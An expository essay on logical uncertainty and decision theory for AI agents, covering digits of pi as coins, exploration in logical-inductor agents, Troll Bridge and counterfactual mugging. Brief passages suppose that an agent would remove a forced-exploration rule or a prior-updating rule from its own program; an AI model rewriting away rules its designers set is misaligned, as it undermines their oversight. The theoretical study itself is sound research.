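Neither theory guarantees anything about a single toss, so an agent of this kind need not bet evenly on the first remote digit it meets. A logical inductor can give every sentence a price of zero on day 23, because the definition allows bad prices on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues have only poor bounds on how fast the prices converge, and they call their algorithm impractical. An agent that tosses a single logical coin can therefore justify even odds only by assuming that it, or whoever designed it, has already learned from many similar digits.

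### Fair to the agent, fair to the predictor

Since randomness depends on the time limit, the same coin can be random for one party and not for the other.

| | Predictor hasn't computed the coin | Predictor has computed the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hasn't computed the coin | Fair to both | Fair only to the agent, which loses money if it accepts even bets from the predictor |
| Agent has computed the coin | Fair only to the predictor, so the agent's choice is hidden | Fair to neither, so the agent's choice is exposed |

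An agent must compute its coin before it can act on the result, and computing it moves the agent from the top row to the bottom row. So by the time the agent chooses heads or tails in matching pennies, it already knows the result, and only the predictor's uncertainty about the coin protects the agent.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that an agent could use logical induction to set its confidence that an opponent will cooperate. A predictor at matching pennies could likewise use it to assign a probability to "the agent will show heads in round n." If the agent's coins are pseudorandom relative to this predictor, with frequency one half, the probability converges to one half and the predictor does no better than guessing. If the coins are computable within the predictor's time limit, the probability converges to the truth and the predictor eventually wins nearly every round, even if nobody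 has told it how the agent chooses.

These results also hold only in the long run. A series stays pseudorandom even if someone publishes its first million answers, because a finite number of terms has no effect on a limit. An agent that plays only a thousand rounds could therefore lose every one while using a coin that meets the definition.

### Pi as a source of coins

Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are pseudorandom in either sense, or even that each decimal digit makes up a tenth of the total in the long run, which Émile Borel proposed in 1909. *Digits of pi* (Roba and Podnieks, 2025) describes Peter Trueb's count of the first 22.4 trillion digits. All ten frequencies were within two standard deviations (about 0.00000013) of one tenth, as one would expect from random digits.

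A number's digits can be evenly distributed and still be easy to predict, so a proof of Borel's conjecture wouldn't show that pi is a good coin. David Champernowne showed in 1933 that every block of digits appears with the expected frequency in 0.123456789101112…, which is the whole numbers written in order. Anyone can work out its billionth digit with a little arithmetic.

Many digits of pi are useless as coins because a predictor can look them up. According to Eurasia Review's *Pi*, a file of 314 trillion decimal digits became public in March 2026.

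Beyond the published digits, a predictor doesn't have to start from the beginning. Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe (1996), in *On the Rapid Computation of Various Polylogarithmic Constants*, gave a method for finding a distant hexadecimal (base-16) digit without computing the earlier ones. It uses the formula

π = Σ (1/16<sup>k</sup>) × [4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6)],

where k runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. Multiplying pi by 16<sup>n</sup> moves the first n hexadecimal digits after the point to the left of it, so the fractional part of the product begins with the next digit. For n = 1, the product is about 50.265. The fractional part, 0.265, times 16 is about 4.2, so the second hexadecimal digit is 4.

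For a large n the product is enormous, but the method never writes it out. To find the fractional part of 16<sup>n−k</sup>/(8k + 1), for example, a computer needs only the remainder when 16<sup>n−k</sup> is divided by 8k + 1, which it can find quickly by repeated squaring. The sum still has about n terms that matter, so the method saves a lot of memory but little time. Bailey and colleagues knew of no such formula for decimal digits.

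They thought that computing one digit of pi might well be about as hard as computing all the digits before it, but that this would probably be very hard to prove. Oesterheld and colleagues don't know whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. Hardness proofs are missing for simpler numbers too. *Computing Bits of Algebraic Numbers* (2011) reports no useful lower bound on the work needed to compute the bits of any irrational algebraic number, such as the square root of 2.

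Even if the digits are as hard to compute as they seem, they make a worse coin than a chain of hashes against a predictor with many machines. The terms of the sum don't depend on one another, so separate computers can each add up a share of them. *The Two Quadrillionth Bit of Pi is 0!* (2010) describes such computations on a cluster. One run, starting near the billionth bit, would have taken one processor 51 minutes, but the cluster finished it in 102 seconds. If an agent with one such processor used a bit from that stretch as its coin, the cluster could predict its choice about 49 minutes before the agent finished computing the bit.

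## Random exploration that a predictor can or cannot foresee

A logical inductor learns the odds of distant digits because each digit is eventually revealed, whatever probability the inductor gave it. An agent that learns from its own actions sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a false belief about another action can last forever. The usual remedy is to toss a coin occasionally and, on some outcomes, take an action that looks worse. What the agent learns from these trials depends on who can predict the coin.

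### Five dollars or ten

An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use this choice to show how self-knowledge can interfere with a decision. If the agent is certain it will take the $10, it assigns zero probability to taking the $5, so calculating its expected payoff given that it takes the $5 means dividing zero by zero. An agent that searches for proofs may even take the $5 because it has proved "if I take the $10, I get nothing." Nesov's diagonal rule blocks this kind of misleading proof.

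A little uncertainty doesn't guarantee sensible beliefs either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It expects a right turn to end badly, because it would have to be damaged to make one. If it turns left only for this reason, it never finds out what lies to the right.

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that a learning agent can get stuck in the same way. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate what it will get from each action, and takes the $5 only if the estimate for the $5 is higher. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the agent would get nothing from taking the $10. This bet lowers the market's estimate for the $10, so the agent takes the $5. The bet applied only if the agent took the $10, so the trader gets its stake back and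 can repeat the bet in the next round.

A reader suggested giving money to traders who would keep the probability of each action above some minimum. Sam Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't hurt the malicious trader, who loses money only if the agent takes the $10. Eisenstat also pointed out that proofs can solve this simple example, because an inductor that becomes certain of every provable statement will learn that taking the $10 is worth $10. Exploration matters in harder problems, where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to.

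### A coin made from the agent's own forecasts

Garrabrant's remedy makes the agent take each action at least occasionally. With a threshold of 1%, the agent goes through three rules in order:

1. If the market gives less than a 1% chance that the agent will take the $5, take the $5.
2. If the market gives less than a 1% chance that the agent will take the $10, take the $10.
3. Otherwise, take the bill with the higher estimate.

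The first two rules are the exploration rules. Suppose the agent has come to prefer the $10. Whenever a share in "the agent takes the $5" costs less than one cent, the agent takes the $5 and the share pays $1. A trader that could foresee these days would buy shares in advance, which would push the price back above one cent and cancel the exploration. The price therefore stays close to one cent, and in the long run the agent takes the $5 on about 1% of days, in a pattern no trader can exploit.

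This is a logical coin, so anyone with enough time to compute the market's prices can work out its outcome. It also solves the original problem, because the malicious trader loses money each time the agent explores by taking the $10 and eventually can't afford to continue. The agent then averages about $9.95 a round.

### Hidden exploration teaches the wrong habit

Garrabrant next changes the reward so that the prediction matters. The agent gets the bill it takes plus $100 times the market's probability that it would take the $5. This is close to Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent. The market can't predict which rounds will be exploration rounds, so its forecast reflects only what the agent usually does.

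| Agent's habit | Forecast that it takes the $5 | Total if it takes the $5 | Total if it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the $5 | 99% | $104 | $109 |
| Usually takes the $10 | 1% | $6 | $11 |

An agent that usually takes the $5 earns $5 more whenever it explores by taking the $10, so it learns to prefer the $10. The market then adjusts its forecast to the new habit, and the agent's usual total falls from $104 to $11. Exploration doesn't lead the agent back to the $5, because taking the $5 now earns a total of only $6. Exploring less often wouldn't help either, because the agent would still earn $5 more from the $10 in each trial.

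The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose again that each player can keep 1 or give the other player 3. If the agent has been cooperating 99% of the time, so has the imitator, and the agent gets an average of 2.97 by cooperating. When the agent explores by defecting, it gets an average of 3.97, because the imitator didn't foresee the defection. The agent learns to defect, the imitator follows, and the average falls to about 1.03. Garrabrant explains that the agent treats the imitator's shift to defecting as independent of its own choice.

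Demski and Garrabrant describe a job interview with the same structure. The applicant wants to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The applicant may benefit from a rare theft during exploration, because the interviewer can't predict it or doesn't think a single lapse is worth punishing. If the applicant normally stole, the interviewer would see that in the code and hire someone else.

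### Exploration that the predictor foresees

Now suppose the forecast comes from a much stronger predictor that can compute the agent's coin. It expects the $5 whenever the agent is about to explore the $5, so that trial earns $105. It also foresees when the agent will explore the $10, and that trial earns $10. The agent learns to take the $5 almost always. (Garrabrant's post says at this point that the agent converges to the 10. That must be a slip, because the same sentence says that exploring the 5 is rewarded and exploring the 10 is punished.)

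The $5 can look better to the agent even if the predictor foresees only some of the trials. Let s be the probability that the predictor foresees a trial, and suppose that it otherwise predicts the agent's usual choice. An agent that usually takes the $10 gets $11 for doing so, and an average of 6 + 99s dollars when it explores the $5. The $5 therefore looks better if s is above about 5%. The threshold is the same for an agent that starts out usually taking the $5.

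In matching pennies, an agent wants a coin that its opponent can't compute, but here it is $93 a round worse off if the predictor can't compute its coin. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that knew when it was about to explore could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. So the agent needs a coin that is easy for the predictor to foresee but hard for the agent itself when it estimates the value of its actions.

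### Predictable exploration

Demski looked for such a coin later in 2017, in *Predictable Exploration*. If the coin is a pseudorandom sequence simple enough for everyone to predict, the agent knows which action it is about to take and again has no good estimates for the others. In games, opponents can predict the coin too. An agent that predictably cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma gives its opponent a reason to defect, so it would learn to defect too.

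Demski's answer to the second difficulty is to explore whole policies, which specify how the agent responds to what it expects of the other player. A policy called NicerBot estimates the probability c that the opponent will cooperate and then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. If it adds 5 percentage points and estimates c correctly, the opponent earns

(1 − c) + 3(c + 0.05) = 1.15 + 2c,

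as long as c is no more than 95%. At 95% the opponent earns 3.05, compared with 1.15 for always defecting. When the agent visibly tries out NicerBot, an opponent that understands the policy should cooperate, and the agent learns that NicerBot pays.

Not every opponent would respond this way, and Demski sets aside two problems. Agents that learn from hidden exploration defect against NicerBot because they treat its estimate of them as fixed. A shrewder opponent might also defect on purpose until the agent tries a more generous policy.

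Demski splits the decision into two stages to hide the coin from the agent but not from the predictor. The agent runs its market for a short time and uses those early prices to choose a policy, sometimes by exploring. It then runs the market for much longer and applies the policy to the later prices. The early market can't predict the exploration coin, so it can still form estimates for every policy. Any predictor that runs longer than the early market can compute the coin and respond to it.

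The two-stage agent also does well when it can compute the prediction itself, as in Agent simulates predictor. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* considers a predictor that fills the box if it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. If the predictor has time to rerun the first stage, the best policy is to one-box with a probability just above 95%, so that the agent takes both boxes nearly 5% of the time and still gets the million.

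The drawback is that the agent makes the important choice, which policy to follow, using an unsophisticated market. If the first stage runs for log<sub>2</sub> n days when the full market has run for n, then on day one million the agent uses a market that has run for about 20 days. Anything the market needs 100 days to learn can't influence the choice of policy until day 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. The early market also can't evaluate every possible way of using the later prices, so Demski suggests policies that depend on only a few important beliefs.

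A reader of *Predictable Exploration* pointed out that an agent could predictably choose a policy whose actions are hard to predict, such as tossing a coin in matching pennies. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) sketches how an agent could learn to do this in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that foresees everything except an external source of randomness. The agent treats each set of odds as a separate option and learns that playing each move with probability 1/3 works best. A proof would have to show that the opponent can't mislead the agent by losing on purpose for a while.

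### Troll Bridge

The two-stage method relies on the predictor responding to an exploratory action as it would if the agent took that action habitually. In the Troll Bridge problem, a troll responds to exploration itself. An agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing safely. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of an exploration rule, in which case the agent gets 0.

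A pessimistic agent never learns that crossing is safe, because it crosses only when exploring, and the bridge always blows up then. An agent that reasons logically has a worse problem, since it gives up crossing even if it starts out optimistic. The argument applies Löb's theorem to the statement "if I cross, I get 0." The theorem says that if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true," then it can prove the statement.

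1. Suppose the agent has a proof of the statement. It then expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so it won't choose to cross.
2. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The statement is therefore true.
3. The agent can follow steps 1 and 2, so it can prove that a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove the statement.

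From then on the agent crosses only when exploring, and every explosion is consistent with what it has proved. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits the results to Eisenstat, notes that an agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop. The size of the possible loss makes no difference. In a version where crossing safely earns 10 and staying earns 0, the agent refuses to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 in an explosion.

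Choosing a policy early doesn't help. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* explains that an early market eventually finds the same proof, as long as its running time keeps growing.

### Is the troll fair?

In *Musings on Exploration* (2018), Alex Appel argues that Troll Bridge is an unfair test because a similar troll could defeat almost any learner. Some learning methods try actions at random, while others give a bonus to options they know little about. The troll can blow up the bridge whenever the learner acts at random or the bonus is large. It could even blow up the bridge whenever a person thinks "I feel like doing something unusual." Scientists use randomised trials to find out what causes what, and Appel sees no reason to expect a learner to do well in an environment that punishes such experiments.

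Appel thought Thompson sampling might escape the troll because it has no separate exploration rule for the troll to detect. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, then takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. But a reader objected that this still involves randomising, and Appel agreed that a troll could punish the agent for crossing whenever crossing wasn't its top-ranked action.

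Demski agrees that a troll that punishes a simple learner's exploration is unfair. Such a learner can still cross if it starts out optimistic, because its successes lead it to keep crossing. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* reserves the name Troll Bridge for cases where the agent refuses to cross no matter what it believed at the start, even though it seems that it could simply cross. If the troll also punished everyone without a record of safe crossings, nobody could build one, and not crossing would be sensible.

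One reader of *Troll Bridge* found the agent's reasoning sane, at least in an older version where the troll acts if the agent's logic is inconsistent. The reader argued that this agent crosses only if it proves that crossing is good, which would mean proving its own logic consistent. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the agent is right not to cross. Demski replied that this is like a chess player rejecting a move because only a bad player would make it, and a bad player would go on to play badly, without looking at what the move itself does.

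Appel is right that Troll Bridge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because the troll rewards or punishes the agent for how it decides. That makes the problem a poor way to compare decision theories. It still exposes a fault in the agent's reasoning. An agent that has crossed safely a thousand times becomes certain that the next crossing would fail, without seeing anything go wrong.

Some logical inductors may avoid this mistake. Paul Christiano questioned the argument by asking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money favored crossing. Demski answered that if prices jump to $1 as soon as a proof appears, that trader loses its money at once. In *Passing Troll Bridge*, Appel found that an inductor whose prices jump this way probably does end up refusing to cross, and that the standard kind appears to have a loophole that also allows refusal. An inductor that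 restricts each trader's bets may distrust the proof, which breaks the first step of the argument and lets the agent cross. Demski considers this unprincipled, because making the agent's beliefs more accurate would then make its decisions worse.

Demski's proposal separates two estimates of what crossing would bring. The first is the agent's ordinary forecast given that it crosses, which must be consistent with any proof. The agent chooses using the second, which can stay at 10 even if it supposes that such a proof exists. The agent would then cross despite the proof, so the first step in deriving the proof fails and the proof never appears. Demski wants the two estimates to agree in real situations, because a bookmaker could exploit any lasting difference, but hadn't yet worked out a theory that achieves this.

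### Exploring less and less

An agent that explores at a fixed rate of 1% never stops making deliberate mistakes. *Density Zero Exploration*, Alex Mennen's 2017 account of an idea of Garrabrant's, looks for a rate that falls to zero but still ruins every malicious trader. A chance of 1/2<sup>n</sup> in round n falls too fast, because the chances add up to only 1 and a rich trader can survive the few explorations that occur. A chance of 1/n works better because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, although a million rounds contain only about 14 explorations on average.

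The trader can still win by choosing when to lie, for example only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chances of exploration in those rounds are ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on, which again add up to 1, so the agent could make the same mistake in every one of them.

Garrabrant's solution gives a positive weight to every set of rounds that an efficient program can pick out, with the weights adding up to 1. If a set has weight w, the agent explores with probability at least w/k in the kth round of that set. The probabilities within each set then add up to infinity, while the chance of exploring in a given round still falls to zero as the rounds go on. But learning can be very slow. If the set of rounds numbered by powers of two has weight 0.1, the guaranteed expected number of explorations in that set reaches one only after 12,367 of its rounds, when the round number has more than 3,700 digits.

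No falling rate is safe if one of the actions is irreversible. Suppose one option destroys everything the agent values and the agent explores it with probability 1/n in each round from the second onward. The chance of surviving through round N is

½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N,

so the agent has one chance in a thousand of surviving a thousand rounds. If it explored rarely enough to have a good chance of never choosing the option, a malicious trader could again keep it away from a good action forever. Appel's examples of actions that nobody should explore include launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward when close to the ground.

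Appel would rather have the agent experiment only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting, and doesn't expect a trap. While the agent is still inexperienced, it could ask a human whenever it suspects a trap. If an agent's program forces it to explore, Appel expects the agent to eventually remove that rule. A reader replied that the agent might keep the rule after recognising that it couldn't judge its options without forced exploration. Another reader suggested that a large agent could learn from simulations of smaller agents, so that most of the fatal experiments happen to the smaller agents.

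An agent with a suitable model of the predictor may not need to discover its influence on predictions by trial and error. Infra-Bayesian agents work with sets of probability distributions and choose the policy that does best in the worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests one in Newcomb's problem against a predictor that reads its policy. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability

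p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

At α = 1 this equals p, so the predictor matches the agent's odds. At α = ½ it is one half whatever the agent does. With the prizes in the experiment, one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55, and the agent consistently chose the better policy on both sides of that threshold. The agent had full information about the rewards and a model in which the prediction depended on its policy, so it didn't have to infer that dependence from explorations the predictor might not have foreseen.

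## Should an agent honour a bet on a digit it has already computed?

In the problems so far, the agent tosses the coin and the predictor tries to predict the result. The predictor can instead toss the coin and make the agent an offer that depends on how it lands. If the coin is a digit of pi, the agent may be able to check that it has lost before deciding whether to pay.

### Paying after the coin has landed

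Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) starts with an ordinary fair coin, tossed by Omega, a predictor that never lies. After tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. After heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed tails, so it could not have signed a contract beforehand that would fine it for refusing. It will never meet Omega again.

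Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying simply costs $100. Causal and evidential decision theory both advise the agent to refuse, because they judge the act by what the agent now knows. An updateless agent pays, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned how the coin fell. The same policy would look best with a very unfair coin, as long as the chance of heads was above 1 in 101, or just under 1%.

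A reader of Nesov's post objected by inventing No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Suppose an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is the better policy only if $4,950 × (1 − p) is more than $10,000 × p, so p must be below about 33%. An updateless agent uses the p it started with even after it meets Omega, when it has little reason to worry about No-mega.

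The case for paying is clearer if Omega asks for $100 after either result, and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, while one that always refuses gains nothing. In Nesov's version, however, an agent that refuses after tails is $100 better off than one that pays.

### A digit in place of the coin

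Later in 2009 Nesov replaced the coin toss with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Omega asks the agent for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided the agent was disposed to hand over the $100 for an even digit. The value of this offer depends on who could compute the digit when the agent chose its policy.

| Who could compute the digit at that point | Value of a policy of paying |
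|---|---|
| Neither | $4,950, as with a physical coin |
| Only the predictor | $4,950 if the predictor ignored parity when it chose the digit, −$100 if it looked for an even one |
| Both | −$100 to an agent that has found an even digit, up to $4,950 to one that hasn't looked yet |

If neither the agent nor Omega can compute the digit, Omega can't have picked it for being even. But if only Omega can compute it, Omega could search for an even digit each time and always collect $100. Nesov assumes this doesn't happen, but an agent that doubts the assumption may still want to pay. If the agent assigns probability f to Omega being fair and 1 − f to it cheating, the expected value of paying is $4,950f − $100(1 − f), which is positive when f is above about 2%.

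If the agent and Omega can both compute the digit, the agent does better to settle its policy before looking. An agent that looks first will refuse to pay whenever the digit is even. Omega foresees this and pays it nothing when the digit is odd. But if the agent always knew the digit, as everyone knows that 2 is even, paying never looked like a good policy.

### Paperclips and staples

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) describes two machines, one that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. Omega computes the millionth digit of pi. The digit determines which machine controls the universe and what the universe can produce.

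| Digit | Who gets control | Paperclips it could make | Staples it could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maker | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Even | Staple maker | 10<sup>20</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |

In the story the digit is odd, and the paperclip maker has checked it. The staple maker then asks for control. Before they knew the digit, both would have agreed that the winner should hand over control, because that would have given each a 50% chance of 10<sup>20</sup> instead of 10<sup>10</sup>. Dai asks whether the paperclip maker must honour this deal, and if so, whether it must also honour the deals it would have made before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2.

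Dai was thinking of two people building an AI together. They could fix now how much weight it gives each person's goals, but those weights will probably look wrong once they know how well the AI can serve each goal. They could instead let the AI work out the weights later, but by then one of them may no longer have anything to bargain with.

Nesov answered that the paperclip maker should keep control. On this view, versions of an agent in different circumstances should choose a plan together, setting aside only the facts on which they differ. After a physical toss, they differ on the result, so they set it aside and agree to pay. But everyone who computes a digit of pi gets the same answer, so they can all use it. Their plan can ignore a world where the digit is different, because no such world exists. By the same reasoning, an agent that has computed an even digit should keep its $100.

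This argument assumes that versions of the agent in impossible worlds, where the digit is different, don't count. Those versions would have computed the other digit, so if they do count, the versions disagree and all have to ignore the digit, as they would the result of a coin toss. Nesov later described the problem as involving four parties, a real pair and an impossible pair, and admitted to no longer knowing the right decision. It seemed wrong that learning the digit put the 10<sup>20</sup> out of reach whatever the digit was. An agent also loses by knowing more in "Agent simulates predictor", though Dai thought the right choice was clearer there.

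### Writing a program that will know the digit

Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument for paying. It assumes that an agent should do whatever it would have committed to doing, and treats making a commitment as writing a program.

1. An AI has to write a program that will face Omega's offer. The AI can't compute the digit, but its program will be able to. The AI gets the winnings.
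2. The AI needs to decide only one thing, which is whether the program pays when Omega asks.
3. This amounts to taking or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
4. An AI that gives each parity a probability of one half takes the bet.

The program therefore pays even when it has a proof that the digit is even, and an agent in its position should pay too.

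Nesov questioned the second step, because the AI could tell the program to compute the digit and act on the result. But Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so the request already reveals the parity, and a program told to pay only if the digit is odd would never pay. The fourth step also holds, since any probability above 1 in 101 is enough.

The assumption about commitment is easier to doubt. A commitment can backfire if somebody punishes agents for making it. Choosing what program to write also differs from choosing what to do oneself, as Slepnev acknowledged. The AI expects to profit from writing a program that pays, but an agent that has just computed an even digit expects no profit from paying. Still, if the agent's decision theory implies that it should refuse, and it expects more such offers about digits it can't yet compute, the same theory gives it a reason to rewrite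 itself into an agent that pays, and so to adopt a different theory.

If Omega chose the digit fairly, the argument supports paying only over facts that the AI couldn't yet work out when it fixed the policy. Slepnev found it startling that a program should pay even after computing the digit, because this seems to require caring about worlds where 2 + 2 = 5 after working out that 2 + 2 = 4. The digit may be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4, but it wasn't obvious to the AI that wrote the program. An AI that can already add would never write a program that pays because 2 + 2 = 4.

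### What if an odd digit were even?

When the digit is odd, Omega must decide what the agent would have done if the digit had been even and the agent had checked it. A reader of Slepnev's post objected that this question has no answer, because an agent that correctly checks an odd digit will find that it is odd. Omega could imagine lying about the digit to an agent that doesn't check, but that wouldn't show what an agent that does check would do.

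In 2009, Nesov proposed that Omega edit the agent's program, replacing the result of the parity test with "even" and running the rest. This works if the program tests the digit once and then acts on the result. If the program tests it again by another method, the two results conflict, and what happens next depends on how many tests Omega edited. An agent that knew Omega's method could also arrange its code to suit that method.

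Another reply is that Omega could compare the lengths of proofs. When the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true in formal logic, because the first half of each is false. Omega could use whichever statement has the shorter proof. If the program always pays, the first statement has a short proof, but proving the second requires proving that the digit is odd. Dai objected that the parity of some digits might have a very short proof, and that an agent shouldn't lose its reward for that reason.

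Slepnev developed this idea in a discussion of Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018). The agent searches through short proofs. Omega searches through medium-length proofs, which are long enough to follow everything the agent does. Only a long proof can determine the digit. Omega pays out if the digit is odd and Omega has proved that the agent pays if the digit is even. The agent finds a short proof that paying loses $100 if the digit is even and gains $10,000 if it is odd, for a total of $9,900 across the two cases.

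The agent pays, because to prefer refusing it would need a proof that a refuser gets the $10,000 without the loss. If it had one, Omega would have a proof that an even digit leads to payment. Since Omega can also prove that the agent refuses, it could combine the two into a medium proof that the digit is odd. That contradicts the assumption that only a long proof can settle the digit.

Slepnev also found a flaw in this model. The agent can't prove that the digit is hard to compute. For all it knows, Omega has a medium proof that the digit is odd and will therefore pay everyone, including agents that refuse. Demski replied that experience or cryptographic assumptions could still make the agent confident that the digit is hard. An agent that relies on a long chain of hashes already needs that kind of confidence.

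Soares and Fallenstein argue that decision theory needs logically impossible suppositions anyway. A deterministic program that compares two actions has to suppose that it takes an action it won't take, and that supposition contradicts its code. The reader's objection therefore applies to ordinary decisions as well as to Omega's offer. But even if decision theory needs such suppositions, some of them may not have a definite answer.

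The difficulty disappears if Omega chooses the digit at random. The 10,000th digit is 8 and the 10,001st is 5, so Omega could toss a coin to choose between them. If the coin selects the 5, Omega can find out what the agent does with an even digit by running it on the 8. The agent then learns from its calculation only which digit Omega chose, so the problem is again the one with a physical coin.

### A prior over mathematics

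Slepnev raised the problem at a 2013 workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. The goal in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (Slepnev, 2013) is an agent that pays Omega but still computes the digit when offered a simple bet. Such an agent would need a logical prior, a set of starting probabilities for mathematical claims. It would get these probabilities from designers who couldn't work out which claims were true, and would keep using them even after it could.

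Two attempts failed. The first built theories by adding axioms at random and rejecting any that quickly led to a contradiction, but it could get stuck when both an axiom and its negation did so. The second scored each theory by the share of consistency checks it passed, and used the scores to decide what would follow if a statement were true. Under this rule, standard arithmetic implied both that arithmetic was consistent and that it wasn't.

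The successful attempt can start with two theories of equal weight, arithmetic plus "the digit is even" and arithmetic plus "the digit is odd." One of them is inconsistent, but the contradiction takes a long proof to reach. The agent samples proofs at random, favouring short ones, to estimate what it would earn by running each possible program. It then runs the program with the highest average.

| Program | $1 bet on the parity, at even odds | Omega's offer |
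|---|---|---|
| Bets on even, and pays Omega if asked | $0 | $4,950 |
| Computes the digit, then takes the winning side or refuses to pay | $1 | $0 |

The agent chooses a program rather than a single action, so it can compute the digit for the bet and still pay Omega. Slepnev's notes don't settle which theories the agent should start with or how to weight them.

### A bit the agent wishes it had not learned

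Agents that learn by logical induction face a similar problem, which is the second of Garrabrant's two obstacles. The first is the difficulty of learning about actions the agent never takes. In the second, an agent can again take $5 or $10. It knows a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but a much stronger predictor doesn't. If b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say $100, if the predictor expects that the agent would take the $5 if b were 0.

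| Policy | Total if b = 0 | Total if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take the $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take the $5 if b = 0 and the $10 if b = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

The agent learns to take the $10 every time. When b is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its payoff, so taking the $10 is better. When b is 1, nothing it does changes what it would have done if b were 0. But before learning b, it would have wanted to commit to the third policy. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. Someone with nothing to hide may refuse to answer a question, even though this hurts them socially, so that refusing won't reveal when they do have a secret.

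An agent with ordinary probabilities can solve the problem by going back to its prior and choosing a policy from there. A logical inductor has no suitable prior to go back to, because its prices don't change the way ordinary probabilities do. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) proposes a substitute, but it requires a reliable way to work out what the agent would have earned with another strategy, which means solving Garrabrant's first obstacle.

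### How much to calculate before choosing

Demski's two-stage method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* handles some of these cases. The agent chooses its policy in a brief first stage, and it pays Omega if the digit is too hard to compute in that stage. If its market needs 50 days to work out a digit and the first stage again lasts log<sub>2</sub> n days, the agent pays before day 2<sup>50</sup> and refuses from then on. If the first stage grew more slowly, the agent would also pay on easier digits, but it would choose its policies using cruder beliefs.

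*Two Types of Updatelessness* explains why the stopping point matters so much here. In Agent simulates predictor, an agent that chooses its policy early finds more money in its own box, but with Omega's offer, the money goes to a version of the agent that the paying agent no longer believes exists. Whether paying is a good trade depends entirely on the starting probabilities.

Demski asks how many tests an agent should run if Omega uses the primality of a large number as its coin. Suppose Omega pays $10,000 if a certain 100-digit number is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, which is below the break-even chance of 1 in 101, so an agent that knows only the length should refuse. If it notices that the number ends in 7, the chance rises to about 1 in 92, and paying becomes the better policy. If it then finds that the digits add up to a multiple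 of 3, the number isn't prime and paying loses $100 for certain.

### Paying for the same digit every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a case in which Omega returns every week with the same offer about the same digit. An updateless agent makes the same calculation each time, so it keeps paying. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 and received nothing.

Demski's larger worry is that an updateless agent may never act on what it learns. Suppose its starting beliefs gave a 50% chance to a world run by lizards, who richly reward agents whose policies respond to new information in the ordinary way. On Earth, the agent still refuses Omega for the sake of the lizards' reward, however much evidence it has that there are no lizards.

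One possible remedy is for the agent to update its prior on old information after a delay. It would eventually stop paying for the repeated digit, but could still pay when Omega used a new one. But an agent that trusts its original prior would want to remove this rule from its own program. Demski answers that agents shouldn't trust their priors so completely, since they are still finding out which prior they would endorse.

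*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, provided its payoffs depend only on how it behaves. The theorem supports Slepnev's assumption about commitment, but only for agents with coherent probabilities. The paper has no such theorem for agents that are uncertain about calculations.

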